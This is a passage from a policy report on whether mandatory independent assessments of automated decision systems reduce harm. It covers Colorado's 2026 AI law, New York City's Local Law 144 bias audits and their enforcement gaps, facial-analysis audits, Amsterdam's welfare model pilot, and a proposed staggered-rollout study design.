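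Such a reviewer may notice things the developers missed, but reports to the same leadership and so is independent only in a weak sense. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct the agency's work. The memorandum replaced one from the previous administration, and a later president could replace it just as easily. It governs federal agencies' use of AI, so it doesn't directly cover the software that Michigan and Nevada use to check food benefits.

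### Colorado

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and those using such systems to assess their impact every year. A company could have written the assessment itself or hired someone to do it, so the law would not have guaranteed an independent assessment either. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that the start date moved from February to June 2026 amid industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that the new law drops both the duty of care and the yearly assessments.

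The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on affected people to challenge decisions. Companies must give notice when they use automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. After an unfavourable decision, a company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The affected person can then have false data corrected and ask for a human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the available evidence and may not simply default to the software's output.

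These rights could help an applicant whose file contains the wrong salary. They are less useful to someone with a correct file and a bad score, because the right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions. Developers must tell their customers about a system's known limitations, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for others. It also exempts activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so it may not cover many of the scores that have caused the most trouble in welfare.

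Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure rules and consumer rights. Until 2030, companies will generally have 60 days to fix a violation before facing legal action, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start beyond 1 January 2027.

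### The case against mandatory assessment

Opponents of mandatory assessment object to its cost and to unclear rules. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that critics of Colorado's 2024 law complained about its broad scope, the burden on businesses adopting AI and uncertainty about how to comply. A company unsure whether the law covers its scheduling software may pay for an assessment that protects nobody.

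The burden is heaviest for small companies because much of the cost is fixed. A $60,000 assessment adds $600 per customer for a vendor with 100 customers, but $20,000 per customer for a vendor with three. Large vendors can absorb the expense, so a mandate meant to restrain them may protect them from competitors. The EU's 2026 amendments simplify paperwork for smaller companies partly for this reason. However, a wrongful accusation harms a claimant just as much when the software comes from a small company. Governments could pay for small vendors' assessments, which would reduce the burden without lowering the standard.

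European lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to ensure that the necessary technical standards are ready, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Without shared standards, two assessors may each invent their own and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. That is a good reason for a delay, but it doesn't explain why developers of hiring and benefits systems should assess themselves once the standards are available.

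Many governments are also worried about losing ground in AI. Mark and Morison found that the United States, the EU and China had all moved towards softer regulation since 2024, although each started from different concerns. Mackenzie-Gray Scott rejects the idea that regulation necessarily holds back innovation. He cites a YouGov survey in which 87 per cent of the British public supported making AI developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Some supporters might change their minds if proving safety delayed a service they needed.

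Whether an assessment is worth the delay depends on how good it is. Suppose a working benefits tool would save $200,000 a month, and an assessment costs $100,000 and takes three months. If 30 per cent of such tools have a serious fault and save nothing, the delay loses an average of $420,000 in savings (0.7 × $600,000), for a total cost of $520,000. Suppose each faulty tool would also do $5 million of damage. An assessor who catches 60 per cent of the faults prevents an average of $900,000 of damage, so the assessment is worthwhile. If the assessor catches only 20 per cent, the assessment prevents $300,000 of damage on average, and the public would be better off without it.

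Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new audit system in Gujarat at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions. No one can apply them to software, because neither the cost of a thorough assessment nor the number of errors it would prevent is well known.

Poor assessments can also do harm by giving false assurance. An official may trust a fraud score more because it has passed an audit, and a company may use the audit to defend itself in court. Colorado's 2024 law would have encouraged that defence, since it presumed that companies meeting its requirements had taken reasonable care. Under the 2026 law, compliance is no excuse for breaking other laws, including those against discrimination. Requiring better assessments, as supporters of mandates might propose, may not be enough to prevent false assurance.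 Gujarat had a mandate with strict penalties on paper for more than a decade before the experiment, but its regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely read the reports that factories paid for every year.

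## Whether required assessments have reduced harm

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented legal mandate for independent assessment of automated decision systems. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Researchers, journalists and state auditors have counted the published audits, examined their contents and tested how the city enforces the law, but they have not been able to establish whether the law has reduced discrimination against job applicants.

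### What a bias audit measures

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer must commission an audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city that it uses such a tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The comparison uses the impact ratio:

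Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

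Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other laws still forbid discrimination. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

A low ratio can also arise by chance. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants and one group has only 20 members, the tool will select seven or fewer of that group about 13 per cent of the time. Compared with a large group that has a selection rate of 0.5, that gives a ratio below 0.8. The city has set no specific test of statistical significance.

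A better ratio doesn't necessarily mean that more women are selected, either. If the employer in the example changed its tool to reject ten more men, it would select 40 men and 40 women. The ratio would rise from 0.8 to 1.0, but the number of women selected would stay the same.

The law doesn't require auditors to examine disability or age. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes such omissions partly to industry lobbying. A tool could reject nearly every applicant with a disability and still have an impact ratio of 1.0 for each sex and race. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, such as a group of 199 people in a pool of 10,000.

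### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the impact ratio leaves them out. Suppose 40 more people apply in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool selects 10 of them. If they were counted, the women's impact ratio would depend on how many of the 40, and how many of the 10 selected, were women.

| The 40 applicants of unknown sex | Women selected | Men selected | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
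|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 140 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| All men | 40 of 100 | 60 of 140 | 0.93 |
| The 10 selected were men, the 30 rejected were women | 40 of 130 | 60 of 110 | 0.56 |

The auditor can't guess applicants' sex from their names, because the city does not allow inferred data. The auditor must report how many people fall into the unknown category, so a careful reader could work out the range of possible ratios, but the published ratio would still be 0.80.

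Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 83 per cent of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, this information was missing for more than half the applicants. For audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, the researchers calculated how far each ratio could move. If all these applicants belonged to one group and the tool rejected them all, that group's ratio could fall below 0.8 in 70 per cent of cases, though the researchers recognise that this scenario is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

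Even without this adjustment, 53 per cent of audits had at least one reported ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for race, or race and sex combined, and some may have involved small groups.

### Averages across jobs

An audit can combine applicants for different jobs, and data from different employers that use the same tool. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for office jobs, and 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men for warehouse jobs. In each job, the sex selected less often has an impact ratio of 0.67. If the auditor combines the two jobs, the totals are 100 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, so the ratio is 1.0.

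*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme version of this problem in real data. The study used records of about 4 million applications, obtained from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The records cover December 2018 to December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90.

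The researchers then examined each job separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of jobs tested. About 11 per cent of the jobs had such a disparity for Black applicants, and those jobs received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. Only 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race, so missing data also affects these figures. But pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each of its models, and an earlier analysis of pooled data by its researchers had found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny.

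Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that no audit of a single employer could detect. Of the people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation every time, more than the researchers would expect by chance. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant it rejected at one company would automatically be rejected at the others.

For tools that give applicants a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that the median measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere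 in the distribution of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which later sold audits using this measure and became one of the most common auditors under the law.

Some audits provide no information about the tool. When too little real data is available, auditors may use test data, and the city sets no requirements for it. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually give every large group a ratio near 1.0, whether or not the tool is biased. Sixteen per cent of audit reports used test data of some kind, and 75 per cent used real data.

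### Null compliance

Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 per cent reportedly use software to manage job applications. That gap overstates non-compliance, because much of this software doesn't score or select anyone and some of the companies don't hire in New York.

The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different legal duties. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and outsiders have little information they could use to challenge that decision.

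In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search employers' websites as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report breaks the law. The employer may not use a tool the law covers, may have misunderstood the rules, may be hiding a bad result, or may have published the report somewhere the students didn't look.

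The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, so some audits that seemed to be missing were just hard to find. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, and compliance may differ in retail or warehousing.

Employers can also choose which results to publish. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose 50 of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish 90 per cent of the good results and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The public would see 45 good audits and 5 bad ones, and might conclude that 90 per cent of tools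 meet the four-fifths rule.

An employer has a reason to hide a bad audit. Publishing it could give evidence to someone suing for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, less than a large discrimination case could cost, and an employer pays nothing if the city never notices the violation.

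### An agency that waited for complaints

The city mostly relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants seldom know that software assessed them. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann says job-seekers are "none the wiser" after a rejection. The city told the news service that it had received no complaints.

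In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city received two complaints in that time. The number may be low partly because complaints went astray. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. A helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer.

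The city had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had published the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

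Neither review gives a rate of non-compliance. The 17 problems were potential violations that no one had fully investigated, and one company may have had several. The city and the Comptroller also checked a sample drawn from lists of companies known to have published an audit, so it would not have included an employer that had ignored the law entirely.

The department's then head told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The Comptroller found that the department had not asked the city's technology office for help when judging possible violations, though it could have.

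### What changed in 2026

The city agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better record-keeping and closer reviews of audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to investigate why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The city said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had hardly looked for any.

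The department has become more powerful since then. A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that his department has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an early focus on areas including algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

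This greater capacity had not yet led to visible enforcement of Local Law 144 by late summer. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. The law's basic weaknesses also remain. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists rule changes planned for July 2026 to June 2027, includes new rules on subscriptions, tax preparers and pedicabs but none on hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. If that study covers only people who already have jobs, it will miss applicants the tools rejected.

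### When an employer stops using a tool

The law may have had an effect that counts of published audits don't measure. Columbia News Service found that some employers had stopped using automated hiring tools in New York even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them for jobs elsewhere. The researchers think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

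Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the software. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of white applicants and 38 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. An employer worried about publishing that figure goes back to having staff read applications. The staff select 50 per cent of white applicants and 35 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The employer no longer has a biased tool or a duty to audit, but Black applicants are worse off. Staff could also treat applicants more equally than the tool did. The law doesn't require employers to measure bias in human decisions, so the public wouldn't learn which had happened.

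The mandate has made public some information that would otherwise have stayed private. Researchers found audits based on random numbers only because employers had to publish them. The mandate has also created a market for auditors, whom other governments could use if they adopted stricter rules. These benefits are for future regulation and did not help any applicant whom a biased tool rejected in 2024.

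### Testing companies in public

Better evidence that outside tests can change a system comes from research that no law required. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and named the companies that made it. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made few mistakes about lighter-skinned men but many about darker-skinned women.

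Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions by then. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, first test | Errors for darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
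| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first study all improved, and in the second test they made fewer errors than Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced public criticism. This suggests that publicity helped. However, Amazon and Kairos had no earlier score, so their software may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. The three companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, so they could have improved their results more on that set than on the faces their customers would submit.

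*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats this work as evidence that independent audits can change what vendors do, but adds that researchers usually build such tests by hand and run them only once. A vendor that fixes a published problem may not be tested again when it releases its next version. The method also requires access to the system. Anyone could pay to send photographs to these services, but an outsider usually can't run claimants' files through a welfare agency's fraud-scoring system.

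Lower error rates are also only indirect evidence of reduced harm. Raji and Buolamwini showed that error rates fell for a group the software had served badly, but they did not measure how much those people's lives improved. Although having one's sex misjudged from a photograph can be humiliating, the study didn't follow anyone who had lost a job or been arrested because of facial analysis.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

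Amsterdam's case is closer to the welfare systems that have done the most damage. The city developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for staff to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint 2025 investigation.

The city did not give the model applicants' nationality or sex. Even so, an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, probably because other facts in their files were related to nationality. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the disparity shrank when they tested the model on old data.

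The city then piloted the revised model on new applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The city dropped it in late 2023.

Amsterdam tested its model for error and bias in different groups before putting it into general use, and stopped when the results were bad. It also learned from the pilot that a correction that works on past cases can fail on new ones. If the city had relied on a single audit of old data, it would have approved a model that treated some applicants unfairly. This is a strong reason to test a system again once it handles real cases.

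The pilot is a weaker argument for a legal mandate, because the city ran these tests by choice. City officials wanted to build an unusually fair system, only a few years after the childcare benefits scandal. An agency under pressure to save money might have defined fairness differently or kept the results private. The pilot also can't show how many people the city protected by dropping the model, because staff still chose whom to investigate, and some of their choices may have been biased too.

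### Counting assessments in Canada

Canada's directive has for several years required federal departments to publish assessments, but outsiders who try to measure compliance run into the same problem as in New York. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in use across the federal government, many more than the number of assessments that departments had published. Some of those tools were outside the directive, for example because they did not make or support decisions about people, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure non-compliance.

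Even full compliance would mean only that departments had completed a questionnaire and, for riskier systems, obtained a review. To learn whether applicants were better off, researchers would need to recheck a sample of decisions made before and after the assessment.

New York City has a similar difficulty with software that its own agencies use. It publishes a yearly list of their algorithmic tools, but Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare which tools they use. A spokesperson said the list released in March 2026 was the longest so far, which could mean that agencies are using more AI, reporting it more honestly, or both.

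### Which outcomes anyone has measured

Lawsuits and regulators have brought some of the clearest results, but mostly after the harm was done. Victims of Robodebt and of Michigan's automatic fraud findings won compensation through lawsuits. The amounts paid don't show how many errors the threat of a lawsuit prevents elsewhere.

| Form of scrutiny | Reason for it | Outcome measured | Outcome not measured |
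|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audits | Legal mandate | Audits published and impact ratios | Discrimination with and without the law |
| Canada's assessments | Legal mandate | Assessments published | Wrong decisions |
| Tests of facial analysis | Researchers' initiative | Error rates before and after publicity | Harm to people misclassified |
| Amsterdam's pilot | City's own choice | Bias in the flags, and withdrawal of the model | Wrongful investigations avoided |
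| Lawsuits over benefits systems | Action by people affected | Compensation | Errors prevented elsewhere |

None of these studies compares harm to vulnerable groups with and without a mandate. Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 makes it impossible for researchers to know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The Gujarat experiment measured pollution, a real-world outcome, but all the factories in it had to submit audits, so it didn't test whether a mandate was better than none.

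Mandates may still work despite this lack of evidence. New York's law has no pass mark, largely lets employers decide whether it covers them and has been weakly enforced, so even a study that found no effect would reveal little about a stricter law. The improvements by Microsoft, Face++ and IBM can't justify a mandate on their own, because the researchers chose the test, controlled the data and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. A law that leaves all three to the companies may have a very different effect.

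### A staggered rollout

A government could measure the effect of a mandate by introducing it in stages and choosing the order at random. Suppose a state requires all large employers to have their hiring tools independently assessed within two years. It randomly assigns half of the employers to the first year and half to the second. During the first year, the second group shows what would have happened without the requirement.

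Researchers would need to measure discrimination without relying on what employers publish. One way is to send fictitious applications that are equally good but have names more common among Black or white Americans, then count invitations to interview. Another set could compare applicants who mention a disability with those who don't, which New York's audits ignore. The effect of the mandate on the gap between two groups would be

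Effect = change in the gap among employers assessed early − change in the gap among employers assessed later

If the gap in interview rates fell from 5 percentage points to 3 among the early employers and from 5 to 4 among the others, the mandate would have reduced it by 1 point. The other 1-point drop would have happened anyway, perhaps because vendors had updated their software. Comparing only the early employers before and after the law would wrongly attribute both points to the mandate.

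Such a study would have to be large. Suppose employers invite 25 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants to interview, and an assessment would raise the rate for Black applicants to 22 per cent. If researchers compared the gaps at the end of the first year, they would need about 55,000 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or about 14,000 for each race in each group of employers. They would need more if applications to the same employer tended to get similar answers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, so a test on this scale is difficult but possible.

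Fictitious applicants would not work for every tool, since assessments like the one from pymetrics require someone to play games. For those tools, the law could require vendors to give researchers anonymized individual results for each job. Bommasani and colleagues had this kind of access under an agreement that did not let pymetrics edit or veto their research.

The design would also have to prevent the two groups from influencing each other. If one vendor serves employers in both groups, it may fix its software for all of them after the first assessment, and the mandate will seem to have no effect. The state could avoid this by assigning vendors, rather than employers, to the early or late group, although there may be too few large vendors for a precise result. If an employer stops using software to avoid an assessment, researchers should still keep it in the study, because its applicants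 may face more or less discrimination as a result.

A welfare agency could use the same approach with its local offices. It would introduce a new fraud score in every office under the ordinary rules, but in some offices, chosen at random, the score would first have to pass an independent assessment and the assessor would keep checking it. Reviewers who didn't know which offices those were would recheck a random sample of refusals and stopped payments, and count the wrong ones among disabled people, migrants and claimants with irregular earnings. They would also have to count delayed payments, since an assessment that prevents errors might also delay help to eligible people.

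The state could also test the parts of a mandate separately. Some employers might only have to publish an audit, as in New York, while others would also have to meet a pass mark or stop using the tool. If discrimination fell only in the second group, other governments would know that publishing an audit is not enough by itself.

The main ethical objection is that people in the late group would wait a year for protection. That is a serious drawback if the mandate works, though nobody would know in advance that it does. New York postponed its own law twice, but each delay applied to every employer at once, so the city gained no comparison group.
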